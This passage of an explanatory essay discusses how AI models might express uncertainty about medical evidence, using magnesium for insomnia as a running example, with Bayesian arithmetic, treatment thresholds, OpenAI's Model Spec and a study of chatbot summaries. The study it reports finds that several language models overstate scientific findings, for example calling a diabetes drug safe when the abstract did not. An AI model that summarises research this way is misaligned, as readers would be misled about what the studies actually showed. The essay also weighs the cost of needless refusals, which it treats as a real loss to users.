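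Mechanisms also affect what a trial can show. *Adding a ‘+’ to ‘EBM’ Is Insufficient and Misleading* (Greenhalgh, 2026) gives the example of a trial of folic acid, which prevents certain defects of the brain and spine in babies. The women started taking it before they conceived, because the structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes by about the 28th day of pregnancy. If the researchers had waited until each woman's first antenatal appointment, they would have found no benefit, however many women they enrolled. Someone who didn't know when this structure closes might then have concluded that folic acid doesn't work.

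Greenhalgh, who works with Williamson on a related project, thinks EBM+ is right about the importance of mechanisms but wrong to review them separately from trials. She points to vitamin D, where large recent trials found no general benefit but mostly recruited people who already had enough of it. If vitamin D helps only people who lack it, those trials don't settle the matter.

The same question applies to magnesium, because people who ate little of it may have benefited more in the trial by Schuster and colleagues. If magnesium improves sleep mainly by correcting a shortage, a trial in well-nourished adults would find little or no average effect. In that case, an answer to someone with a poor diet should give a higher estimate of the benefit than the trial average suggests.

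### How often animal results carry over to people

When researchers have tested a treatment in animals but not yet in people, an obvious starting point for the probability that it will work is how often such treatments have succeeded in the past.

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) combines 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Of the 281 treatments first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, 50% had reached some kind of study in people, 40% had reached a randomised trial and 5% had won regulatory approval.

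Their paper also reports 86% "concordance" between positive animal and clinical results. This figure is a ratio between two success rates, but a hurried reader, or a model summarising the abstract, could take it to mean that 86% of treatments that work in animals also work in people. Among 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each, 79% of the animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of all clinical studies and 50% of the randomised trials. Ineichen and colleagues calculated the ratio of the clinical share to the animal share for each treatment, then pooled the ratios. If 80% of a treatment's animal studies and 69% of its clinical studies were positive, its ratio would be 0.86, even if regulators later rejected it.

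Many of the early clinical studies were also small and had no control group, and Ineichen and colleagues relied on each study's own conclusion about whether it had succeeded. They suspect that weak study designs in both animal and human research explain why so many promising treatments never reach patients.

The approval rate probably underestimates how many treatments have some real benefit, because approval depends on money as well as biology. Companies have little reason to seek approval for a cheap mineral that anyone can sell. Multiplying the 40% of treatments that reached a randomised trial by the roughly 50% of such trials that were positive gives a more generous estimate of 20%. This estimate is crude, because some positive trials are wrong and some untested treatments would have worked. Approval rates also differed by field. Regulators had approved 20% of the cancer treatments, though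 there were only 15, and 1% of the 166 treatments for diseases of the circulatory system.

Estimates of how often animal results carry over to humans can depend heavily on which treatments researchers count. *Animal to human translation*, a review of earlier estimates, describes a study of 101 papers that announced promising new treatments based on animal data. Researchers later tested 16 of the treatments in clinical trials, and 12 had a positive result. The success rate was therefore 75% among the treatments tested in people and 12% among all those announced.

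*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* looked at rodent studies of acute injuries. Of the 83 drugs that had reached human trials and had enough data to classify, only three were clear successes, meaning new drugs approved for the use tested in the animal studies. Another four succeeded with caveats, and 29 were approved for other uses. Magnesium was among the 15 failures, but it was tested as a treatment for acute injury, so its failure is weak evidence about its effect on sleep.

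Even the meaning of the 5% figure has shifted as people have repeated it. Ineichen and colleagues counted treatments that researchers had tested in animals, whatever the result. *The 5% Problem*, a study of how later papers have used the figure, describes it as a share of the treatments that succeeded in animals. The two shares are different but probably close, since most published animal studies are positive.

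### Updating on one small trial

Suppose a new treatment starts with a 5% probability of working, and a small randomised trial then finds a benefit. How much this should change the estimate depends on the trial's power and false-positive rate. Power is the chance of detecting a benefit if there is one, and the false-positive rate is the chance of reporting a benefit if there isn't. Suppose the power is 40%, as it easily could be in a small trial, and the false-positive rate is 5%.

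Suppose 1,000 treatments like this one each have their own small trial. Fifty of the treatments work, and the trials detect 20 of those. The other 950 don't work, but 5% of their trials, about 48, show a benefit anyway. About 68 trials are therefore positive, and 20 of those are right, so a positive trial raises the treatment's chance of working from 5% to about 30%.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

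odds after the trial = odds before the trial × (power ÷ false-positive rate)

Before the trial, the odds that the treatment works are 5 to 95. The trial's result is eight times as likely if the treatment works (40%) as if it doesn't (5%), so the new odds are 40 to 95, or a probability of about 30%. This is six times the earlier probability of 5%, but the treatment still probably doesn't work.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. A poorly run trial might report a benefit from a useless treatment 20% of the time, for example because participants guessed who was taking the placebo.

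| Probability before the trial | After a positive trial with 5% false positives | After a positive trial with 20% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 67% | 33% |

Evidence about mechanisms mostly affects the starting probability in this calculation. If good evidence about how a treatment acts in the human body justified starting at 20% instead of 5%, the same trial would raise the probability that the treatment works to more than 50%.

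An extreme case shows why the starting odds matter. Howick describes a trial in which someone prayed in July 2000 for patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. Patients in the prayer group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and both differences were statistically significant. Almost nobody believes that prayer changed the past, because no known mechanism runs backwards in time. A person who began with odds of one in a million would multiply them by 8 and remain unconvinced. Howick thinks the trial's flaws are enough to dismiss it, since mortality was no better and the researchers may have picked the favourable outcomes afterwards. A Bayesian can doubt the result without first finding a flaw.

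The arithmetic above uses only the fact that a trial was positive, which overstates the evidence from a result that barely reaches statistical significance. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a p-value of 0.05 can multiply the odds by at most about 7, even if the real effect is exactly the size the trial observed. The main result of Schuster and colleagues has a p-value of 0.049.

### The magnesium answer

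Magnesium should be given a higher starting probability than an untested drug, because it acts on known receptors in nerve cells and many older people are low on it. A supporter of this view might start with a 20% chance that magnesium has a small average effect on insomnia. Multiplying the odds by 7 for the trial by Schuster and colleagues would raise this to about 64%. Some of the other trials support an effect and others count against it, so settling on about 60% is a judgement, and another careful person might say 45% or 70%.

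A benefit that most users would notice is much less likely, because magnesium beat placebo by so little in the trial by Schuster and colleagues. The model might therefore answer:

> Magnesium probably helps, but only a little. I think there's about a 60% chance that it eases insomnia slightly, on average, and about a 15% chance that most people who take it would notice a difference. It can calm nerve cells, and some small trials found a benefit, but others found none. Your chances may be somewhat better if you eat few foods that contain magnesium. These are my own estimates, and reviewers who have graded the evidence call it low certainty.

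Readers of the GRADE version learn that magnesium "may" ease insomnia slightly. They also learn from this version that a slight benefit is more likely than not and that a noticeable one is unlikely. If the model answered hundreds of questions this way, researchers could eventually check its probabilities against better trials, whereas it would be much harder to show that a "may" was wrong.

### Plausible mechanisms that misled doctors

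Critics of this view can cite many past failures of mechanistic reasoning. The heart rhythm drugs that suppressed extra beats but increased deaths had a plausible mechanism, as did bloodletting and the advice to put babies to sleep on their stomachs. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that critics can also cite aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that US regulators approved in 2021 largely on mechanistic evidence and that its maker later abandoned.

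Hormone replacement therapy (HRT) is a harder case for the philosophers, because the mechanism and the observational studies both suggested a benefit. Researchers thought that oestrogen protected the heart by lowering fats in the blood, widening blood vessels and making clots less likely. One study compared 2,656 women who took hormones with 3,437 who didn't, and the women on hormones seemed less likely to die from any cause except cancer. But in 2002, a large randomised trial suggested that the treatment did more harm than good. Howick points out that the earlier researchers had noticed that women who didn't take HRT were also more likely to be victims of homicide. Since hormones don't prevent homicide, the two groups must have differed in other ways.

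Some researchers still think HRT protects the heart in women in their fifties. Even so, two kinds of evidence supported each other and still misled doctors about older women. Agreement between two kinds of evidence is weaker support when either kind is unreliable.

Howick urges caution about mechanisms because researchers often miss part of one and, even when they know the parts, can't easily predict what will happen when a drug disturbs them. He cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. A long chain of reasoning is also weaker than it sounds. If a treatment depends on five steps, and each has an independent 80% chance of working as expected, the chance that all five will is about 33%.

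Howick would still accept reasoning from a mechanism if researchers knew all the important links and how they behaved under treatment, and if the reasoning allowed for complexity and chance. His example is radiotherapy for a goitre (a swollen thyroid gland) large enough to press on the windpipe. Studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and a smaller obstruction lets more air through. Howick thought this was enough to conclude that radiotherapy would help patients breathe. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that it did.

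Magnesium doesn't meet Howick's conditions. For a capsule to improve sleep, it has to raise magnesium in the right parts of the brain, the increase has to calm enough of the right cells, and this has to produce sleep that the person experiences as better. Researchers have evidence for some of these steps, partly from animals, but nobody has shown the whole sequence in people taking an ordinary supplement.

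Jones and colleagues object that critics treat all mechanistic studies as equally poor. Some are randomised trials and others are experiments on cells, and reviewers can check each for bias with a suitable tool. This is fair, but a well-run experiment on cells can still be part of a poor explanation of what happens in patients. Greenhalgh, who is sympathetic to mechanisms, notes that nothing comparable to GRADE exists for choosing between equally plausible mechanistic accounts. The lack of such a method matters more for language models than for most experts, since a model can produce a fluent account of a mechanism for almost any supplement in seconds.

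Supporters have a better reply, which is that most treatments tested in animals already have a plausible mechanism, so the low approval rate already includes those that failed despite having one. On this view, counting a mechanism as evidence means giving it only as much weight as the success rate of similar mechanisms justifies, which is often very little. A model that starts from the success rate of drugs with plausible mechanisms must not then raise its estimate because this drug has one too, since that counts the mechanism twice. If it regularly makes this mistake, its predictions will come true less often than its stated probabilities imply, and its calibration scores will suffer.

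### The weight of evidence

A single probability can also hide how much evidence is behind it. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the "weight" of the evidence. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and another holds an unknown mixture. With no reason to expect either colour, the chance of drawing white is one half for both urns. But we know more about the first urn, and a few draws from the second could change our estimate for it a great deal.

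Medical claims can differ in the same way. Imagine a migraine drug that relieved 300 of the 1,000 people who took it in large trials, which gives the next patient about a 30% chance of relief. A new supplement has no trials, but a model guesses that it also has a 30% chance of helping, based on the supplement's mechanism and on similar products. The model might give this guess about as much weight as a trial in which 3 of 10 people improved. If the next ten people to try each treatment got no relief, the estimate for the drug would fall from 30% to 29.7%, while the estimate for the supplement would fall to 15%.

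A reader who sees only "30%" can't tell which treatment it describes. Both numbers could be perfectly calibrated, and they are equally useful for a bet placed today, but the difference between the treatments matters to someone deciding whether to wait for more research, or to a funder deciding which treatment to study next.

This is a serious objection to giving a probability alone, and the usual reply is that the model can give a second number for how easily its estimate would change. Defenders of mechanisms make a similar distinction. Jones and colleagues say that a treatment's effectiveness is established only when we can be highly confident both that it works and that further research won't make us much less confident. GRADE's rating also measures something close to weight, so an answer can reasonably combine a model's probability with a published grade.

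Bayes' rule can show how far an estimate would move. Suppose a new trial of magnesium had a 90% chance of detecting a small effect, which would take about 1,000 participants, and the usual 5% false-positive rate. If the trial were positive, the 60% estimate would rise to about 96%. If it found nothing, the estimate would fall to about 14%. The model could therefore add one sentence to its answer:

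> My 60% could easily change, because one large, well-run trial might push it above 90% or below 20%.

An answer about compression stockings and symptomless blood clots on long flights would not need such a warning, because the evidence is of high certainty.

The extra sentence relies on the same judgement as the original estimate, so a model that misjudges how likely magnesium is to work may also misjudge how much a new trial would change things. Readers can't easily notice either mistake. The two numbers also aren't enough to decide whether to take the capsule. A 60% chance of a slight benefit might be enough reason to take a cheap mineral with mild side effects, but far too little reason to take a sleeping pill that can cause dependence.

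## The view that an answer should serve the decision the person faces

Someone who can't sleep and asks about magnesium will either buy it or not, even if the research is unsettled. Supporters of this view want a model to work out what the person is deciding and provide whatever would help them decide well, including a recommendation where one makes sense. Decision analysts worked out the mathematics behind this approach in the 1970s, and some public health researchers made similar arguments early in the covid-19 pandemic.

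The main argument of those who hold this view is that doing nothing is also a choice, and a person who turns down a treatment that would have worked loses the benefit. A model that only lists doubts has in effect either advised the person to do nothing or left the advice to wellness influencers. Waiting for better evidence is seldom an option, because high-certainty evidence is so rare that a model that gave advice only when it had such evidence would rarely give any.

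Guideline writers also judge evidence partly by its use. The GRADE handbook defines certainty, for a guideline, as how sure one can be that the estimates are adequate to support a recommendation. The same evidence may therefore be adequate for one decision but too weak for another.

### The treatment threshold

In 1975, two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out how likely a disease must be to justify treatment when a doctor isn't sure the patient has it. They extended their method in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Felder and Mayrhofer (2017) point out in *Threshold analysis* that the original formula ignores the risk that the treatment fails. But the same arithmetic applies when the only doubt is whether the treatment works.

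Let *p* be the probability that a treatment will work for someone. Let *B* be the net benefit if it works, after subtracting its price and side effects, and let *H* be the harm if it doesn't, again including the price. Going without counts as zero. On average, taking the treatment then gains the person:

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

The treatment is worth taking if this is above zero, which means that *pB* is greater than *H* − *pH*. Adding *pH* to both sides and dividing by *B* + *H* gives the threshold:

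*p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

Suppose a woman would pay $30 for a month of slightly better sleep, and a month of magnesium costs her $10, including the bother and the occasional upset stomach. If it works, she is $20 better off, and if it doesn't, she has lost $10. Her threshold is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%. The estimate in the previous section gave magnesium about a 60% chance of easing insomnia slightly, so she should try it, and she gains $8 on average. The threshold would be the same in any unit, because it depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit.

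Suppose a sleeping pill has equally good evidence and the same 60% chance of the same slight benefit, but the risk of dependence brings its total cost to $25. The threshold rises to 83%, so she should not take it.

| Choice | Worth if it works | Cost and harm either way | Threshold | Estimated chance | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium, for slightly better sleep | $30 | $10 | 33% | 60% | Try it |
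| Sleeping pill, for slightly better sleep | $30 | $25 | 83% | 60% | Avoid it |
| Magnesium, for someone who wants a difference he can notice | $60 | $10 | 17% | 15% | Probably not worth it |

The dollar amounts are invented, but they show how equal evidence can justify opposite advice. A reviewer using GRADE's phrases would write that either product "may" ease insomnia slightly, and someone giving probabilities would say 60% for both. The man in the last row and the woman in the first want different things from a capsule, and a trial could not resolve that difference.

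If a treatment's harm would outweigh its benefit, no probability that it works is high enough to justify taking it. Healthy kidneys remove excess magnesium, but badly damaged ones may not, so a supplement could harm a person with kidney failure far more than losing $30 would. Even proof that magnesium improves sleep wouldn't make it a good choice for that person.

The formula leaves out the weight of the evidence, which matters when the person can wait for a better study or stop partway. For example, someone can easily stop a month's course of capsules, but not an operation.

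A bigger problem is that *H* is often unknown. Howick and colleagues found that Cochrane reviews often give no figures on harms. A doctor in 1986 could have used this formula for the heart rhythm drugs, entered a decent probability of benefit and a small harm, and got a result in favor of prescribing them. Supporters therefore need to treat an unstudied harm as uncertain, with an average well above zero for anything that acts strongly on the body.

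### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

GRADE's designers accept a version of this argument by letting a panel make a strong recommendation on weak evidence in five exceptional situations. MAGICapp describes these as situations in which the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) describes two situations in which a panel can make a strong recommendation on weak evidence. The first is when a disease is often fatal and doctors have no effective alternative. The World Health Organization strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir for avian flu for this reason, although the evidence came from seasonal flu. The second is when two treatments seem to work equally well but one is safer or cheaper. For instance, some early lymphomas appear to respond as well to antibiotics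 as to radiotherapy or removal of the stomach, and the antibiotics do much less harm.

In the remaining exceptions, panels advise against a treatment. Azathioprine with prednisone might help people with a scarring lung disease, but it certainly causes substantial harm. Newer blood thinners work about as well in pregnancy as older ones, but indirect evidence suggests they could harm the baby. Testosterone treatment probably improves quality of life in men with low testosterone, but weak evidence suggests it helps existing prostate cancer spread.

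The evidence of benefit was weak for both oseltamivir and azathioprine, yet patients got opposite advice because the threshold for treatment differed. The potential benefit of treating a deadly infection is so large that even a small chance of it is enough, but a drug known to cause serious harm needs a good chance of a large benefit.

Panels use these exceptions freely. Chong and colleagues examined eight Irish national guidelines, half of them about emergencies, and found 151 strong recommendations. Of these, 78 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty, and another 18 rested on no studies at all. They could match 55 of the 78 to one of the five situations, but no guideline had given that as its reason. Most of the remaining 23 concerned local procedures, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task.

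Dying patients can lose money, time at home and the chance of a treatment that works, though sellers of unproven cancer cures also tell them that they have nothing to lose. A model that relied on the exception for deadly illnesses would therefore have to check for those losses first. It could also improve on the Irish panels by telling the person which exception it was using.

### The dispute over face masks

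In April 2020, covid-19 had no vaccine and no known treatment, and deaths were rising steeply. Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues argued in *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis* (2020) that governments should encourage everyone to wear masks without waiting for trials.

The existing trials were discouraging. One review pooled ten trials of masks against influenza and found 22% fewer laboratory-confirmed infections, but the confidence interval ran from 49% fewer to 20% more. Another covered 31 studies of respiratory illness, found small reductions that were not statistically significant, and concluded that the evidence was too weak to support widespread mask use against covid-19. Greenhalgh and colleagues knew of no trial that had tested cloth masks on the general public, although the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had just advised Americans to wear them.

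Greenhalgh and colleagues replied that the trials didn't fit the question. In one of them, people had worn their masks less than half the time during a flu outbreak, and people afraid of dying might take more care. Laboratory work showed that the virus could survive in the air for hours and that surgical masks seemed to block the particles carrying it. As many as half of infections seemed to come from people who had no symptoms yet and didn't know to stay at home. Models suggested that even a small fall in transmission could greatly relieve hospitals. Greenhalgh and colleagues argued that because masks were cheap, a modest chance that they worked was reason enough to wear them. They compared masks to parachutes, which people use without waiting for a randomised trial.

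Critics thought this underestimated the harms. Martin, Hanna and Dingwall (2020), in *Urgency and uncertainty*, wanted more attention to unintended consequences and noted that even healthcare workers can struggle with masks. Lazzarino, Steptoe and colleagues (2020), in *Covid-19*, warned of possible side effects. Robling (2020), in *Variable uptake of face masks could reinforce health inequalities*, observed that even parachutes need quality control and trained users. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson had judged the trials insufficient to support masks for the public, but Greenhalgh (2020), in *Face coverings for the lay public*, argued for a different interpretation.

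Much of this argument was about *H*. Both sides could claim to be cautious, because one feared the virus and the other feared the effects of a hasty policy. Greenhalgh and colleagues acknowledged that masks might make people careless about hand washing and distancing, and asked researchers to test this urgently. The formula can't settle which side was right, but it shows that studies of behaviour were as relevant as studies of filtration.

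The critics' strongest point was about wording. In a summary for the public, Greenhalgh and a co-author had written that "the science says yes" to masks. Martin and colleagues objected that such advocacy risked promoting policy "based more on eminence than evidence". They were right about that sentence, even if the advice was sound. "Nobody has shown that masks work, but wear one, because it has little downside and might save lives" would have been just as easy to follow. A model that recommends something on weak evidence should also say that the evidence is weak, or people who find out later may stop trusting it.

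### When to ask first and when to decline

Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper added the option of testing before treating. A doctor should withhold treatment when the disease is unlikely enough, treat when it is likely enough, and order a test only between those two thresholds. The thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is, and on the treatment's possible benefits and harms. The easiest test for a chatbot is to ask the person a question.

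Suppose one in 20 people who ask about magnesium has serious kidney disease, and the capsules would do that person $300 of harm on average. The other 19 gain $8 each, as in the first example. If the model recommends magnesium to everyone without asking, the average loss is about $7 per person. If it recommends magnesium to nobody, the average is zero. If it first asks about kidney disease, everyone answers correctly, and it recommends magnesium only to those without the disease, the average gain is $7.60 per person, and each person spends a few seconds replying.

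A question is worth asking the person only if some answer would change the model's advice. The model could often save time by stating the condition in its advice instead ("unless you have kidney disease"), which works as well as a question if people read it and know their own health. Asking is better when there are many conditions or when the person might skip over the one that matters.

A model should decline when it can't support any advice and a wrong guess could do serious harm. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document describing how the company's models should behave, gives an example. A user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name. Guessing that the pill is ibuprofen violates the spec, and so does replying only "I can't answer that."

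On this view, the value of a refusal depends on the help it directs the person to. If a parent asks how much of an adult sleeping medicine to give a toddler, the model should give no dose and tell them to call a pharmacist or doctor, who can give a better answer. Where no such help exists, a cautious partial answer may do less harm than no answer. Developers can train models to abstain, but they first need a rule like this one for when abstaining helps.

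For someone asking about magnesium, the model might then write:

> It's reasonable to try magnesium for a month if slightly better sleep would be worth the price to you. The trials were small, and any benefit will probably be slight. If you have kidney disease or take other medicines, it's safest to talk to a doctor or pharmacist first. If you notice no difference after a month, there's little reason to continue. Have you already tried regular bedtimes and less caffeine? They may be a better place to start.

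Lopresti's review was about routine treatment, so this answer doesn't contradict it. A treatment can be a poor choice as routine care for insomnia patients and still be a fair one for a healthy person who would happily spend $10 on a small improvement.

### OpenAI's stated policy

Parts of OpenAI's policy come close to this view. OpenAI's rule of thumb in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec is that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. This becomes more important as the model's uncertainty increases and the consequences of a mistake get worse. By that rule, the model can usually leave out a doubt that should not affect what anyone does.

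OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't measure how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so a model can't use it to decide how sure it must be before it answers. It also suits questions with a known answer, such as the dose used in a trial, better than unsettled ones. "Magnesium may help a little" could be a fair summary of the evidence whether or not magnesium turns out to work.

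The same version told models to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asked for them, and to use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be". A model following that default wouldn't volunteer the 60% estimate for magnesium.

OpenAI revised the document in August 2026 and again on 29 October. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should now be transparent about what they do and don't know and should help users make their own decisions. The revision also removed most of the detailed guidance on style, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in practice. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

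OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) says that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and lists "explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence" among the company's aims. OpenAI tested models on HealthBench, its set of health conversations with scoring guides written by physicians. It also had physicians write answers to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. They rated the answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the new model for free users, above those from both the physicians and the older models. GPT-5.5 Instant also failed less often to ask for context it needed.

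OpenAI also reported that the share of health answers its automated monitors flagged for a factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months, but it did not give the share itself. If the share was 1% before, it would have fallen to 0.29%, which is still 2.9 million in every billion answers. The company produced these figures itself, using criteria it chose. They describe a model that it retired from ChatGPT in October, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). In November, OpenAI began offering developers versions of its newer models that can search an index of medical evidence and cite what they find.

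### Advising millions of strangers

A model rarely has information about how much the person asking would value a month of better sleep, or about their kidney health. It can describe the trade-off and leave the decision to the person, as the sample answer does with "if slightly better sleep would be worth the price to you". This works well for a $10 supplement, but less well for a drug whose worst side effect the person has never experienced and can't easily imagine. A model with a memory of earlier conversations could infer some of the person's priorities. Infobae reports that the October 2026 Model Spec allows this in an example about comparing job offers, provided that the model shows its assumptions and lets the user correct them.

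A wrong default is more dangerous when many people receive it. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly health users asked about magnesium, 230,000 people would get much the same advice. If one in 1,000 of those had kidneys too weak for it and the advice didn't mention kidneys, 230 people would be at risk. Supporters reply that excessive caution reaches just as many people, and that a mistaken refusal would deprive each of the other 229,770 of a small benefit. A company can also correct its model much faster than a profession can retrain its doctors.

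But someone has to notice the mistake before it can be corrected. Researchers discovered the deaths from the heart rhythm drugs because a trial had kept some patients on placebo, whereas a chatbot that gives everyone the same advice has no comparison group. This is a good reason to save firm defaults for the low-regret cases that GRADE describes and to make other advice depend on the person's answers.

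The company behind a model also has an interest in direct answers, because users like them and may come back for more. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) promoted a March update partly for cutting "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the update reflected user feedback. Removing useless caveats helps everyone, but users who complain about caveats can't always tell which ones are useless.

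Companies can also profit from caution. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes OpenAI's usage policies as part of the company's effort to protect itself from liability, even though ChatGPT still drafts contracts on request. Those policies also cover medical advice, and earlier versions already included a line about advice that "requires a license", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. A company can therefore gain from offering a product that advises freely while its terms disclaim responsibility for the advice.

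Neither incentive depends on how much the answer helps or harms the person asking. Supporters can answer that this is a reason for outsiders to check the advice, since withholding it would still serve the maker's interest in avoiding lawsuits. The physicians in OpenAI's comparison rated how helpful each answer would be for a health decision, but they judged only the text. A proper check would follow the people who received the advice to find out what they did and whether they were better off.

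## How often models claim more than the studies show

Even a careful probability or a sensible recommendation is of little use if the model has misreported the studies behind it. Researchers have measured how often models misreport studies by comparing their summaries with the original papers, checking their medical advice against guidelines, and asking chatbots awkward health questions. The results range from almost no overstatement to overstatement in nearly three-quarters of summaries, partly because the models differ and partly because each team counted something different.

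### Summaries of scientific papers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from four leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were summaries of 100 full medical articles.

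Two researchers then read every text for three signs of a broad conclusion. The first is a generic, which is a statement about a whole category with no quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second is the present tense, because "the drug lowers blood sugar" applies to more people than the patients studied. The third is advice given instead of a description of the result. If a summary had at least one of these signs and the original had none, Peters and Chin-Yee counted it as an overgeneralisation. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and mostly agreed with the first two.

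One example concerns dulaglutide, a weekly injection for type 2 diabetes. The original abstract concluded that 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg a week controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with the disease, some of whom also took metformin or insulin, but did not change their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The claim of safety was not in the abstract's conclusion. LLaMA's sentence also leaves out the dose, the comparison with placebo, the lack of any effect on body mass index and the 26-week duration, so a reader could easily suppose that researchers had followed these patients for years.

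Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table gives the number of summaries that had one, which differed greatly between models. Peters and Chin-Yee tried the accuracy prompt, an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies, on only some of the models.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
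| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Most news reports quoted a range of 26% to 73%, which comes from subtracting the original 20 from the figures for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the announcement from Peters's own university, Utrecht, turned this into a statement that chatbots produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% is for one model given one prompt on medical abstracts, and it counts conclusions broader than the original, whether or not they were false.

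Models seldom made the opposite mistake. With the simple request, ChatGPT-4o widened the conclusions of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of 3.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summaries because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 wrote twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts contained, and a study of 100 abstracts can easily miss a real difference of that size. ChatGPT-4.5, which did differ significantly, wrote only one more broad conclusion than Claude 3.7.

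Peters and Chin-Yee also report that newer models tended to do worse. LLaMA's figure rose from 51 to 89 between versions, and ChatGPT-4o wrote more broad conclusions than GPT-4 Turbo. ChatGPT-4.5, the newest model in the study, wrote fewer than either. They think this may be because OpenAI had released it only as a preview and had not finished developing it. That would fit their suspicion that the later stages of training reward confident answers, but one model is not enough evidence to confirm it.

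The study provides much less evidence about sciences other than medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already had a broad conclusion, which left few that a model could broaden.

### Models compared with expert writers

Human writers exaggerate too, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with ones written by specialists. The specialists had summarised the same 100 medical articles for other doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. Their summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion, but summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in these models' summaries as in the specialists' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

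Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that the chatbots were "five times more likely" than experts to oversimplify, and the paper's abstract uses nearly the same wording. The figure comes from an odds ratio of 4.85, which overstates how much more likely a common event is, because odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it. If 30 of the 100 specialist summaries had contained a broad conclusion, that ratio would mean that about 68 in every 100 model summaries did, a little more than twice as many.

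The comparison did not include Claude, and including it might have narrowed the gap. It also compared the models with unusually careful writers, since experts write Journal Watch for other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office or a marketing department, with more reason to hype a finding, might well have overgeneralised more often.

### Asking for accuracy

In this study, asking the model to be accurate made exaggeration more likely. The odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high with the accuracy prompt as with the simple one (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), and DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions nearly doubled. Claude 3.5 was the exception and improved slightly. Another prompt, which told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

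Peters and Chin-Yee compare the result to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this explanation. Their counting method may also have contributed. They counted a whole summary as too broad if it contained a single broad sentence, so any instruction that led a model to write more would tend to raise the count. They also tried only one wording of the request, which didn't mention specific kinds of inaccuracy, such as leaving out the dose or duration.

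Temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, had a larger effect. At zero, the model nearly always chooses the most likely word. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7, so Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using zero when the stakes are high. Ordinary chatbot users mostly can't do this because the apps don't offer the setting.

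### Whether a broad sentence is a mistake

An obvious problem with Peters and Chin-Yee's method is that neither the present tense nor a generic is wrong in itself. Researchers run trials to learn about patients who were not in them. If a large, well-run trial found that a drug prevented strokes, it is reasonable to conclude that "the drug prevents strokes", and a patient who asked for a summary probably wants to know what will happen now rather than what happened to the trial's participants.

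Some of the counted changes look harmless. One abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed the verb to "is associated with." Its summary kept the population and the comparison, and the change of tense seems unlikely to affect a patient's decision. The dulaglutide summary is more worrying because it omits facts that a doctor would want.

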